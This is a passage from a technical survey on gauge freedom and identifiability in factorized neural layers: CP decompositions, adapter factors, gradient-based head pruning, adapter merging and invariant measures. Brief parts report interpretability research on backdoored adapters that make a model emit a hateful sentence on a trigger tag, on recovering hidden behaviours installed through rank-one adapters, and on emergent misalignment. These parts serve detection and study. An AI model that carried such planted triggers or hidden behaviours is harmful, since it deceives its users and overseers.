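| Inputs | Outputs | Largest N that passes the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 700 |
| 512 | 512 | 43,833 |

For 64 inputs and outputs, the limit is about half the limit that the same count gives for an unsymmetrized tensor. A layer with 512 inputs and outputs and 2,048 hidden units is well within the limit for its size.

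Passing the count does not guarantee uniqueness. With ten inputs, one output and two units, the left side is 38 and the right side is 55. Yet for any four linear expressions a, b, c and e,

ab + ce = a(b + c) + c(e − a),

so no single-output layer with two or more units has a unique set of units. The count misses this because the two units can produce only matrices of rank four or less, which form a much smaller set than all symmetric 10 by 10 matrices. Particular weights can also be exceptions in a layer that is otherwise unique. With four inputs, two outputs and two units, generic weights satisfy the independence condition and are unique, but the units x₁² and x₂² are still replaceable.

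### Powers instead of products

Usevich and colleagues study polynomial networks that, with one hidden layer, compute W₂(W₁x)ʳ, where the power r acts on each entry of W₁x. The coefficients of this polynomial form a tensor with r + 1 indices, whose CP decomposition has factor matrices W₂ and r copies of W₁ᵀ. Because the copies are equal, the tensor is symmetric in its input indices, so the function determines the whole tensor.

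Let k₁ be the k-rank of W₁ᵀ, whose columns are the incoming weight vectors, and let k₂ be the k-rank of W₂. For d₁ hidden units, Kruskal's condition becomes k₂ + rk₁ ≥ 2d₁ + r, or

r ≥ (2d₁ − k₂)/(k₁ − 1),

if k₁ is at least 2 and W₂ has no zero column. For two squares and two outputs, the right side is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, so squares are enough. With a single output, k₂ drops to 1 and the right side rises to 3.

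Identifiability also limits the number of hidden units. There are only d(d + 1)/2 linearly independent quadratic expressions in d variables, so a layer with three inputs can have at most six linearly independent squares. If the layer has a seventh hidden unit, at least one square is a linear combination of the others, and its output weights can be shifted onto them without changing the function. Higher powers raise this limit.

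### Many layers

According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, many theoretical results go no further than two layers of weights, partly because CP has limited flexibility. Usevich and colleagues prove a theorem about finite identifiability in deeper networks by reducing the problem to pairs of successive weight matrices.

The deep network, with widths d₀, d₁, …, d_L from input to output, is finitely identifiable if the corresponding two-matrix network for every hidden layer ℓ is finitely identifiable. The two-matrix network for layer ℓ has min(d₀, …, d_{ℓ−1}) inputs, d_ℓ hidden units and d_{ℓ+1} outputs.

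A network whose layers never get wider is finitely identifiable for every choice of activation powers of 2 or more, provided that every layer has at least two units. The output layer may have a single unit if the last power is at least 3. For example, a network with squared activations and widths 64, 32, 16 and 4 is finitely identifiable.

An encoder-decoder network narrows to a bottleneck of width b and then widens. The encoder works as before, but each hidden layer of the decoder must satisfy d_ℓ ≤ r_ℓ(b − 1), where r_ℓ is the layer's power. With a bottleneck of 16 units, decoder layers can have up to 30 units for squares and 45 for cubes. The bottleneck limits every later layer because all the information about the input must pass through it. Usevich and colleagues add that stronger tensor theorems relax the bound for squares to b(b − 1)/2, or 120 units here.

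For any widths of at least 2, powers of at least 2d_ℓ − 1 are enough. This is mostly of theoretical interest, since a layer with 100 units would need the 199th power to meet this condition. Treating each bias as the weight of a constant input extends the results to networks with biases, with slightly different bounds.

### How tensor uniqueness enters the proof

The output of a polynomial network is a polynomial in x whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of these coefficients with respect to the weights. At generic weights, its rank is the dimension of the set of functions the network can represent. Each hidden unit has one free scale, so the rank can't exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The network is finitely identifiable exactly when the rank reaches this bound.

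The rank at generic weights is at least as high as at any particular choice, so the proof needs only one choice of weights that reaches the maximum. Usevich and colleagues add one layer at a time and choose the earlier weights to be as simple as possible:

1. They set the early weight matrices to identity matrices, padded with zeros where the widths differ. In a network of squares, the successive layers then compute x₁², x₁⁴ and so on, and do the same for the other inputs that fit through the narrowest layer.
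2. They treat these pure powers as new variables, z₁ to z_m. The last two weight matrices now form a network with one hidden layer and the inputs z.
3. Kruskal's theorem, or any other proof of tensor uniqueness, shows that this small network is identifiable, so its Jacobian has the maximum rank.
4. The monomials in x that are not captured by z separate into groups that can't cancel each other, so the last layer's Jacobian also has the maximum rank. Combined with the result for the earlier layers, this gives the rank for the whole network.

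### Finitely many, but perhaps more than one

Like the dimension counts for attention layers, a rank calculation can miss a separate set of weights with the same function. Usevich and colleagues give an example, which squares the two outputs from before. One network first computes x₁² and x₂², then squares their sum and their difference, which gives the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Another network starts with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂² and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. It squares both and uses the identity

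(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)².

The two networks have the same widths and compute the same function, but rescaling and reordering can't turn x₁² and x₂² into (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². In either network, every pair of successive weight matrices is unique when considered alone.

These are special weights, so generic weights might still have only one representation. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that they do whenever the assumptions of their theorem hold. They originally made the stronger claim that a deep network is unique exactly when each pair of successive matrices is, but withdrew it after finding a mistake in the proof. The example above refutes that claim for particular weights, and a network of cubes with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1 refutes it for generic ones. Both of this network's pairs are identifiable, but it has 12 parameters after removing the free scales, and its output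 is a homogeneous polynomial of degree nine in two variables, which has only ten coefficients. The corrected theorem does not cover this network because its condition treats the second pair as having two inputs instead of three. According to Usevich and colleagues, Massarenti and Mella (2025) claim to prove in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* that generic weights are unique.

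These theorems do not cover stacks of bilinear layers, such as the transformers that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues build, because each unit in these stacks multiplies two different linear expressions. The stacks have the same kind of freedom between layers as stacks of lightning attention. If the second layer reads only the first layer's output, we can replace the first layer's D by GD and the second layer's L and R by LG⁻¹ and RG⁻¹, for any invertible G, without changing the function. A polynomial network has only one matrix between consecutive hidden layers, so it has no internal index for G to act on.

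### ReLU and gated layers

Most networks outside this family use non-polynomial activation functions. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), is the simplest to compare. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) only for c ≥ 0, a hidden unit can be rescaled by any positive number but not by a negative one.

For generic weights, the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer determines its units up to order and positive scale. The function is linear except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. A unit with incoming weights a and bias β switches where a·x + β = 0. If no two units switch at the same place, the change of slope across each kink is the outer product of that unit's output vector and a, which determines both up to scale. This holds for any number of units, even with a single output. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has kinks along the two axes, and a rotation would move them.

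The exceptions come from the fact that a kink does not show on which side the unit is active. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t has no kink, we can reverse several units at once if the leftover linear terms cancel. For example,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

For the input (1, 2), both sides equal 3, but entirely different units are active. Generic weights don't allow such cancellations.

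Deeper ReLU networks have more serious exceptions, which form a set of positive measure. The first hidden layer never outputs negative numbers, so a unit in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative outputs zero for every input, and its outgoing weights are arbitrary. If the unit has four incoming weights and a bias, with random signs, the probability of this is 1/32. Usevich and colleagues cite a theorem, parallel to the result for powers, that deeper ReLU networks are generically identifiable if their layers never get wider, but these exceptions mean it can't hold for all weights outside a set of measure zero. In polynomial networks that satisfy the assumptions of the corresponding theorem, the exceptions do have measure zero.

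No three-index tensor represents the function of a gated layer that has a nonlinear function on one side. Tarasov and colleagues note that one can still stack the three weight matrices into a single array and decompose it, but the index that labels the matrices plays no part in the layer's computation. A CP decomposition of this array might well be unique, but its terms would not correspond to steps in that computation.

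## What can be said about a single factor

In a CP layer that satisfies Kruskal's condition, the full weight determines every term, so a researcher can describe the terms one at a time. In an adapter or a value-output product, the full weight determines only the product of the two factors, so a researcher who wants to describe a single rank coordinate needs a reason to prefer the stored factors over every other pair with the same product.

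### The argument

1. Two sets of factors with the same product give the same function, so a statement about what the layer computes is either true for both or false for both.
2. Many statements about a single rank coordinate are true for one set of factors and false for another set with the same product.
3. Such a statement is therefore not about what the layer computes, unless something besides the function favours the factors for which it is true.

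One can object to the first premise that a layer's computation includes its intermediate steps, since a computer running an adapter calculates Ax before multiplying it by B. But even if we count Ax as part of the computation, its axes play no role, because B combines the entries of Ax linearly and no step in the layer treats them separately. Engineers can also multiply out BA and add it to the frozen matrix W₀, after which the computer never calculates Ax.

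Despite gauge freedom, a statement about one rank coordinate may correctly describe the stored arrays, which is all that someone editing those arrays needs. We can also weaken the statement so that its truth doesn't depend on which equivalent factors we choose, for example to "in some version of the factors, one rank coordinate responds to recipes". Any nonzero vector in the row space of A is a row of A in some version, so the weaker statement means only that the row space contains a vector that would give such a coordinate.

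### What each kind of freedom leaves readable

The second premise depends on which gauge transformations are available. The table applies to a two-matrix product BA with full-rank factors and r ≥ 2.

| Remaining freedom | Readable | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| GL(r) | BA, its rank and its singular values; the column space of B and the row space of A | every single column of B and row of A; the size of a factor; angles between internal vectors Ax |
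| O(r) | everything readable under GL(r); the size of each factor; lengths of internal vectors and angles between them | every single column of B and row of A; which of their entries are zero |
| Scale and order | everything readable under GL(r); the direction of each column and row, up to sign; which of their entries are zero; the effect of deleting a rank coordinate | the size and sign of a column; whether one coordinate is more active than another |
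| Order alone | all of the above, including sizes, signs and comparisons between coordinates | the numbering |

Under O(r) freedom, the size of a factor is readable but its individual columns are not, because a rotation preserves the size and mixes the columns. Scale-and-order freedom allows each column to be rescaled separately, which changes the factor's size but leaves the directions of its columns readable.

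Most adapters have the full GL(r) freedom. Attention with query-key normalization and no learned gains comes close to having only O(r) freedom, and CP layers usually have only the freedom to rescale and reorder their components.

### Does the third coordinate encode cooking?

Suppose a researcher finds that the third rank coordinate of an adapter is active only on recipes, and concludes that it encodes cooking. The adapter has rank 3, and its activations Ax are (0, 0, 4) on a recipe and (4, 0, 0) on a contract. We can add the first row of A to the third and subtract the third column of B from the first without changing BA. If b₁ and b₃ are the original first and third columns of B, the two versions compare as follows.

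| | Original factors | New factors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the recipe | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Activations on the contract | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 4) |
| Output on the recipe | 4b₃ | 4b₃ |
| Output on the contract | 4b₁ | 4b₁ |
| Output on the contract without the third coordinate | 4b₁ | 4b₁ − 4b₃ |

In the new version, the third coordinate is equally active on both texts. Deleting it, which researchers often treat as a causal test, now changes the output on the contract as well. The deletion does intervene on the layer's computation, but what it removes depends on the version.

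The researcher can still report that the adapter adds 4b₃ to the layer's output on recipes, and that the row space of A contains a direction that is active on the recipe but not on the contract. A linear classifier that predicts the topic from Ax can reach the same accuracy in every version, because its weights can cancel G.

If only rotations were free, the original claim would still fail. If only scale and order were free, the claim would hold as long as the researcher identified the coordinate by its direction instead of its index, but the activation value of 4 would still be arbitrary.

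### Head rankings under rescaling

The same problem affects automated decisions such as pruning, which removes the parts of a network ranked least important. Engineers rank the parts by the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, which measures how quickly the loss changes as those weights change.

If we double a head's query matrix and halve its key matrix, every attention score stays the same. But each small change to the key matrix now has twice the effect on the scores, so its gradient doubles, while the gradient of the query matrix halves. Kim tested how much such rescaling affects the decisions that engineers base on gradients.

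The main experiment has 66 audits. Each covers one attention layer and either its query-key or its value-output product, in one of seven models fine-tuned for sentence classification. Kim rescaled the 12 heads of a layer by different amounts, from 0.125 to 10. No predicted label changed, and the outputs differed only by rounding error. However, the median overlap between the lists of the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling was only 1/3. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average.

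The largest effect on accuracy occurred in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim ranked all 144 heads by gradient and removed the 22 with the lowest scores, once using the original factors and once using rescaled ones. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92% with the original factors and to 94.84% with the rescaled ones. The two lists of removed heads had 18 in common, but the list from the original factors included every head in the last layer, while the other happened to leave out two of them.

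This is the most extreme of 14 such comparisons. Rescaling by factors between 0.5 and 2 was enough to open a gap of 17.89 percentage points in a paraphrase-detection model. In a model for film reviews, the gap stayed below one point even though the lists differed.

### Any ranking, and any size

Kim also proves that rescaling can produce every possible ranking. Let a and b be the squared lengths of the gradients for the two factors of one head. Rescaling by c changes the head's combined score S to

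S² = ac² + b/c².

If neither gradient is zero, S² has a minimum of 2√(ab) and grows without limit as c approaches zero or infinity. To obtain a given ranking, we choose target scores above every head's minimum, in the desired order, and solve for each head's c. For example, if a = b = 8 for one head and a = b = 2 for another, their scores are 4 and 2. Rescaling the second head by c = 3 raises its score to 4.27 and puts it first. In a trained DistilBERT model, Kim used this construction to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer without changing any prediction.

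A further theorem shows that, when B and A have full rank and r is at least 2, deleting one rank coordinate can change BA by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards. The amount depends on which of the equivalent pairs of factors is used. For example, diag(2, 1) has smallest singular value 1 and can be written as a product of diagonal factors. Subtracting t times the second column of B from the first and adding t times the first row of A to the second leaves BA the same, but the change from deleting the second coordinate grows from 1 without limit as t increases from 0.

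| t | Rows of B | Rows of A | Rows of BA without the second coordinate | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0), (−1, 1) | (2, 0), (2, 1) | (2, 0), (−2, 0) | 2.24 |
| 10 | (1, 0), (−10, 1) | (2, 0), (20, 1) | (2, 0), (−20, 0) | 20.02 |

The matrix has size 2.24, but deleting one of its two rank coordinates can change it by 20, depending on how the matrix is factored. The change is always at least the matrix's smallest singular value, because deletion leaves a matrix of rank r − 1 and the nearest such matrix is that far away. A researcher can therefore report this lower limit as a fact about the layer, but not the effect of deleting a particular coordinate.

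### Six trained adapters

Kim trained three adapters of rank 16 for film reviews and three of rank 8 for paraphrases, then rescaled their rank coordinates without mixing them. Each film-review model has 384 rank coordinates in total, and each paraphrase model has 288. Kim compared the 12 coordinates with the largest gradients before rescaling with the 12 largest afterward. The median overlap was 41.7% for film reviews and 33.3% for paraphrases, far above the 3% or 4% expected from random choices, but more than half of the list still changed in the median case.

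Accuracy hardly depended on the choice. After removing the lowest-ranked quarter of the coordinates, the median difference between the two versions was 0.34 percentage points for film reviews and zero for paraphrases. Removing the highest-ranked quarter instead gave median differences of 1.03 and 0.25 points. This ambiguity may therefore matter little to an engineer who only wants a smaller adapter. It is more serious for someone who wants to know which coordinates matter, because the list of coordinates is the result they need.

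These adapter experiments understate the freedom, because mixing the coordinates would also replace the outer products that add up to BA.

### Remedies, and how unbalanced real models are

Three alternatives to raw gradients gave identical top-three lists in all 66 attention audits:

- deleting a head's output and measuring how much the model's outputs change;
- multiplying the length of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights, so that c cancels;
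- balancing the two factors to equal size before computing gradients.

Deletion works for heads because a head's output is the same in every version. It doesn't work for a single rank coordinate, because what gets deleted depends on the version. The other two remedies cancel rescaling but not mixing. For general G, Kim's invariant score rates the product as a whole, not individual coordinates. Agreement between versions doesn't guarantee a good decision, since two balanced versions can give the same list of heads to remove, and removing them can still harm the model.

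These audits transformed the models deliberately. To see how unbalanced ordinary models are, Kim measured eight public checkpoints, seven for text and one for images. The scales needed to balance their heads all lay between 0.837 and 1.077, much closer to 1 than even the mildest rescaling in the audits. Fine-tuning a DistilBERT model for three epochs barely changed its balance. The experiments show that gradient rankings are not properties of the function, but they give no reason to think that the rankings in ordinary checkpoints are as distorted as in the ELECTRA example.

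Some compression methods deliberately rescale or rotate weights to make them easier to store, so a later pruning step may start from less balanced factors. Even when factors are equal in size, their columns may be mixed, because a rotation can change every column of a factor without changing the factor's size.

### Merging adapters

Engineers sometimes combine several adapters into one to give a model all their skills. They can average either the updates or the factors, and the results generally differ, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* shows by expanding the product. For two adapters with equal weight, averaging the factors gives

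½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms pair the output directions of one adapter with the input directions of the other. With N adapters there are N(N − 1) such cross terms, and *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out that none of them corresponds to a trained adapter. Each adapter's own update also shrinks to 1/N² of its size, which for eight adapters is 1/64 instead of the intended 1/8. Larger factor weights correct the size but don't remove the cross terms.

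Gauge freedom makes the cross terms arbitrary. Suppose we merge two adapters that both have the update BA, so the merged adapter should have it too. If one has factors B and A and the other has −B and −A, the averaged factors are both zero and the merged adapter does nothing. If the second has factors 10B and A/10 instead, the merged update is about three times too large. Factor averaging is exact when all the adapters share the same A, so it should do less harm to adapters that started from the same random A and stayed close to it.

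Other merging rules also depend on the factors. TIES keeps the largest entries of each array, takes a vote on the sign of each entry, and averages the entries that agree with the majority. *Mostly Reading* applies TIES to A and B separately, so flipping the signs of one rank coordinate in both factors of an adapter changes the votes but not the adapter's function. A merging rule avoids this problem only if it gives the same result for all factors with the same product. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges adapters to suit a user's preferences, still averages the factors by default.

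The simplest remedy is to average the updates and, if the result must stay small, replace the average with its best rank-r approximation. *Latent Merger* (2026) includes this method among its baselines. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) instead computes new factors from each update, rotates them to match those of a reference adapter, and then averages them. The result no longer depends on the stored factors, but it still contains cross terms and depends on the choice of reference.

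*TwistedMerge* (2026) tested several rules for merging trained adapters by rewriting each adapter's factors without changing their product. The rewriting changed the merged update when the rule simply averaged the factors, but the merged update stayed stable when the rule used the full updates or aligned the factors first. The test used a small network with one adapted layer and does not show that the stable rules give better accuracy.

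### Cosine similarity between internal vectors

Researchers often compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Inside a factorized layer, this cosine depends on the gauge, so the same two inputs can look similar, unrelated or nearly opposite while the layer's outputs stay the same. For example, the internal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first row of A by 3 and divide the first column of B by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the row by 3 and multiply the column by 3, the cosine is −0.8.

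In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured this effect in two small image classifiers by transforming the vectors that enter the last layer and compensating in that layer's weights. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average for handwritten digits and by 0.05 for photographs. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The Jaccard index (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list) was 0.72 for both kinds of image. That means roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same, so the paper's statement that about 28% of neighbours changed is too high.

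Cain's conclusion that hidden vectors in general are defined only up to an invertible matrix is too broad for vectors that come straight out of a ReLU. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the preceding weights cannot absorb a matrix that mixes coordinates, and the experiments had to insert the transformation as an extra step. In a factorized layer, A absorbs such a matrix completely. Matrix factorization models, which approximate a table of numbers by BA, have the same freedom. Cain cites work by Steck and colleagues showing that cosine similarities between the vectors these models learn can be arbitrary.

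### Reasons to prefer the stored coordinates

The argument about rank coordinates does not rule out other reasons to prefer some factors, and training might provide one. Common optimizers treat each stored number separately, so they may favour some coordinates. But those coordinates need not match topics a person would recognize.

Sparse activations would be better evidence. Suppose each of 16 rank coordinates is active on 1% of tokens, and no two are ever active together. A rotation that mixes all 16 would make each new coordinate active on 16% of tokens, so the stored axes would give sparser activations than almost any other choice. If the activations instead followed the same bell curve in every direction, all choices of axes would be equally sparse.

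A researcher could test for such a preference by comparing the stored factors with randomly rotated ones:

1. Rescale the rank coordinates so that their activations vary equally, and adjust B to compensate. Otherwise one large coordinate could dominate all the rotated ones.
2. Draw a random rotation R, replace B by BR and A by RᵀA, and check that the outputs are unchanged.
3. Measure sparsity, or label the coordinates and score the labels, by the same procedure for both versions. Whoever assigns the labels should not know which version is which.
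4. Repeat this with many rotations and see where the stored factors fall in the distribution of scores.

Rotations are convenient here because they can be sampled uniformly at random, whereas GL(r) has no uniform probability distribution. If the rotated coordinates score as well as the stored ones, a label such as "cooking" reflects the subspace and the labelling procedure rather than anything special about the coordinate. If the stored coordinates score clearly better, training has favoured their axes, though some other set of axes might score even higher.

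Another response is to change the adapter so that its coordinates can no longer be mixed freely. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) apply ReLU to Ax and keep only the k largest entries before multiplying by B. Mixing the coordinates, or rescaling only one, would change which entries survive. The remaining freedom is the order of the coordinates and one positive scale shared by all. This adapter is no longer linear, so engineers cannot add it to the frozen matrix after training.

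Masiak and colleagues trained such adapters to contain a backdoor that made the model repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain tag appeared. They searched for a small set of coordinates that was necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. Deleting the set they found removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag. In ordinary adapters of the same rank, the sets covered half of the coordinates or more, and deleting them was no more specific than deleting the same number of random coordinates.

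That is what we would expect if the stored coordinates of an ordinary adapter have no special meaning. But the modified adapter is sparser as well as more nearly unique, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Running the same search on randomly rotated versions of the ordinary adapter would help separate them.

### Adapters of rank one

In a rank-one adapter, the update determines the directions of the column b and the row a up to sign, so a researcher can read them directly. The scale and sign of the activation a·x are still arbitrary. Positive rescaling preserves a ranking of texts by activation, but changing the sign of both vectors reverses it, so both ends of the list are worth examining.

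*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) installs hidden behaviours in a language model through rank-one adapters, then tries to recover the trigger and the resulting behaviour from the adapter's vectors. To deal with the sign, it scores each vector with both signs and keeps the better score. In control tests, the readings named a different adapter's target in at most 2% of cases, and random directions never produced the target, so having two attempts does not explain the successful readings. However, choosing the better sign requires knowing the answer, so an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have to consider both readings.

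Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, read rank-one adapters on a larger scale. They adapted every attention and feedforward matrix of a 32-billion-parameter language model, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters recovered 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Each adapter has one activation per token, so the 448 adapted matrices give 448 activations. A language model examined the texts on which each activation was highest and classified 22% of the activations as cleanly monosemantic, meaning they respond to one clear thing. The rate for the model's ordinary neurons is roughly the same.

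So even when the function determines a direction, the direction often has no simple description. Steering the model along these directions was also inconclusive, with noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation. The evidence for the labels is therefore mainly correlation with text.

Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, on all 448 activations together. The share of cleanly monosemantic features rose to 62%. This step reintroduces some gauge dependence, because each activation has its own free scale. An autoencoder that minimizes squared error gives the most weight to the largest activations, so rescaling a few adapters could change the features it learns, unless one first normalizes each activation. The vectors b of the query, key and value adapters also depend on the gauge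 of the frozen model, because they lie in the internal spaces of its attention heads.

A measurement can be well defined and still fail to explain behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked an adapter vector during training that alternated between risky and safe advice, and measured how sharply the vector's path turned at each step. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had linked a sharp turn to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly in general. In the new experiment the path also turned sharply, at step 200, but the turn did not coincide with a change in misalignment. Multiplying the vector by a constant does not change the angles in its path, so the free scale cannot explain this mismatch.

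## Measurements that do not depend on the choice of factors

A researcher with no reason to prefer the stored factors can still measure quantities that are the same for all equivalent factors. For a two-matrix product with full-rank factors, Kim points out that these quantities are all functions of BA, because any two pairs with the same product lie on the same orbit. Researchers have used this approach for attention heads, gradients and whole networks of bilinear layers.

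### What the product determines

The rank of BA, the column space of B and the row space of A are the same for all equivalent factors, and none of the three requires a notion of length.

Singular values depend on how we measure the lengths of inputs and outputs, because they are the amounts by which a matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1) has singular values 2 and 1. If we measure the first input in a unit half as large, its numerical value doubles, the matrix becomes diag(1, 1), and both singular values are 1.

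Once we have chosen the units, we can compute the singular values without multiplying B by A. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the r by r matrix (BᵀB)(AAᵀ). Replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A turns this matrix into Gᵀ(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)G⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. In the factorization of diag(2, 1) that we rotated by 45 degrees, BᵀB is the identity and AAᵀ has rows (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). Their product has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the squares of the singular values 2 and 1.

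### Attention without separate queries and keys

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites attention heads so that only the two combined matrices appear, QKᵀ and VO in the notation used here. QKᵀ determines which tokens a head attends to, and VO determines what it copies from them. The paper describes keys, queries and values as "intermediate results in the computation" of these matrices, in a passage that McCormick (2025) quotes. It adds that running a model this way would be very inefficient, so the rewriting is only for analysis.

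For a model with one attention layer and no feedforward layers, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" multiplies the combined query-key and output-value matrices by the token embedding and unembedding matrices. This gives two tables indexed by tokens for each attention head. The first shows how strongly token b attends to an earlier token a. The second shows how much attending to a raises the score of each possible next token c.

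These two tables also do not depend on the rotation shared by the whole stack, which acts on the residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to). The rotation cancels because the tables' rows and columns are tokens.

Without the embeddings, the two combined matrices respond differently to a change of residual coordinates. An invertible matrix S turns VO into S⁻¹(VO)S, which has the same eigenvalues, but turns QKᵀ into S⁻¹(QKᵀ)S⁻ᵀ, which generally does not. Elhage and colleagues identify heads that may delete information by looking for those that mostly attend to the current token and whose VO has large negative eigenvalues. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also uses the eigenvalues of QKᵀ, and interprets one of about −5.2 as suppressing attention to certain tokens. This interpretation is justified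 only if there is a reason to allow only rotations of the residual stream, such as a normalization step that divides by the length of the vector.

Rotary position embedding makes QKᵀ incomplete, because the score at distance t depends on QRᵗKᵀ. If Qₚ and Kₚ hold the two columns for one coordinate pair, θ is its rotation speed and J is a rotation by 90 degrees, the pair contributes

cos(θt) QₚKₚᵀ + sin(θt) QₚJKₚᵀ.

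The two matrices QₚKₚᵀ and QₚJKₚᵀ do not depend on the gauge, and together those of all the pairs determine every score.

### Singular directions inside a head

Several recent papers split the combined matrices with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where the vectors u are perpendicular to each other and so are the vectors v. If the singular values are all different, the terms are unique. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies this to QKᵀ. *Beyond Components* (2025) learns which singular directions of each head matter for a task and finds several functions within single heads. It also changes the strength of value-output directions related to gender and reports that this affects which pronoun the model chooses.

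Removing a singular term, unlike deleting a rank coordinate, has the same effect for every choice of factors. But each term need not be a separate mechanism, because the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the mechanisms are perpendicular.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts singular vectors of the value-output product into lists of tokens for heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The sign of each vector is arbitrary, as with rank-one adapters, so both ends of each list matter.

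*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads by how much their subspaces overlap, which avoids relying on individual directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces, then studies how pairs of pieces contribute to QKᵀ. If we change the gauge and transform the pieces accordingly, each pair's contribution stays the same. Rerunning the method on transformed weights could test whether it would find the corresponding pieces when it starts from other factors.

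### A gradient score for the whole product

Kim's audits showed that rescaling the factors changes how heads rank by raw gradients. Kim therefore derives a score for a product W = BA. The score stays the same when B is replaced by BG⁻¹ and A by GA, for any invertible matrix G.

Let Z be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W. The gradients with respect to the factors are D_A = BᵀZ and D_B = ZAᵀ, and both depend on the gauge. Small changes to the factors change W by (ΔB)A + B(ΔA) to first order. The score is the length of the projection of Z onto the space of all matrices of this form.

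To find that part, let Π_B be the projection onto the column space of B and Π_A the projection onto the row space of A. They split Z into four perpendicular parts:

Π_B Z Π_A, Π_B Z(I − Π_A), (I − Π_B)Z Π_A and (I − Π_B)Z(I − Π_A).

Changes to the factors can reach the first three parts but not the last, because (I − Π_B)B and A(I − Π_A) are both zero. The squared score is therefore

‖Π_B Z‖² + ‖ZΠ_A‖² − ‖Π_B ZΠ_A‖².

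Z and the two projections are the same for all equivalent factors, so the score is too. Engineers don't need to compute Z, because the score also equals an expression in the factor gradients. With P = BᵀB, N = AAᵀ and C = D_A Aᵀ, its square is

tr(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr(N⁻¹D_Bᵀ D_B) − tr(N⁻¹CᵀP⁻¹C),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. This requires inverting only two r by r matrices.

For example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and let Z have rows (3, 4) and (12, 7). Two ways of factoring W give the following values.

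| | B = (1, 0), A = (2, 0) | B = (2, 0), A = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for A | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Gradient for B | (6, 24) | (3, 12) |
| Length of both gradients together | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| Kim's score | 13 | 13 |

The score is √(3² + 4² + 12²). It excludes the 7 because, to first order, small changes to these factors cannot change the bottom-right entry of W.

A score that does not depend on the choice of factors cannot order the rank coordinates within a product. Swapping the first two coordinates is a gauge transformation, so an invariant score must give both the same value. Letting the scores move with their coordinates does not help. Suppose a continuous score depends only on W, Z and a coordinate's outer product, and every choice of factors gives the same list of scores, possibly in a different order. Rotating two coordinates gradually by 90 degrees exchanges their outer products.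 During the rotation, each score varies continuously but can only take values from a fixed finite list, so it stays constant. The two scores must therefore be equal.

The score can compare whole products, such as the value-output products of different heads. The loss must depend on the factors only through their product. Query-key pairs with rotary embedding violate this assumption, and Kim notes that weight decay applied separately to each factor does too.

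Kim also calculates the smallest joint gradient length that any equivalent factors can have. This matters for privacy-preserving training, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a threshold. In the table's example, the minimum is 15.7. Training with a threshold of 20 shortens the first version's gradient but not the second's, while a threshold below 15.7 shortens the gradient in every version.

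### Comparing two networks by their tensors

For networks of bilinear layers, one can go beyond a single product and compare entire functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their measure tensor similarity. For a single layer, it works as follows:

1. Symmetrize both weight tensors. Output i of the two layers then has symmetric matrices Sᵢ and Sᵢ′.
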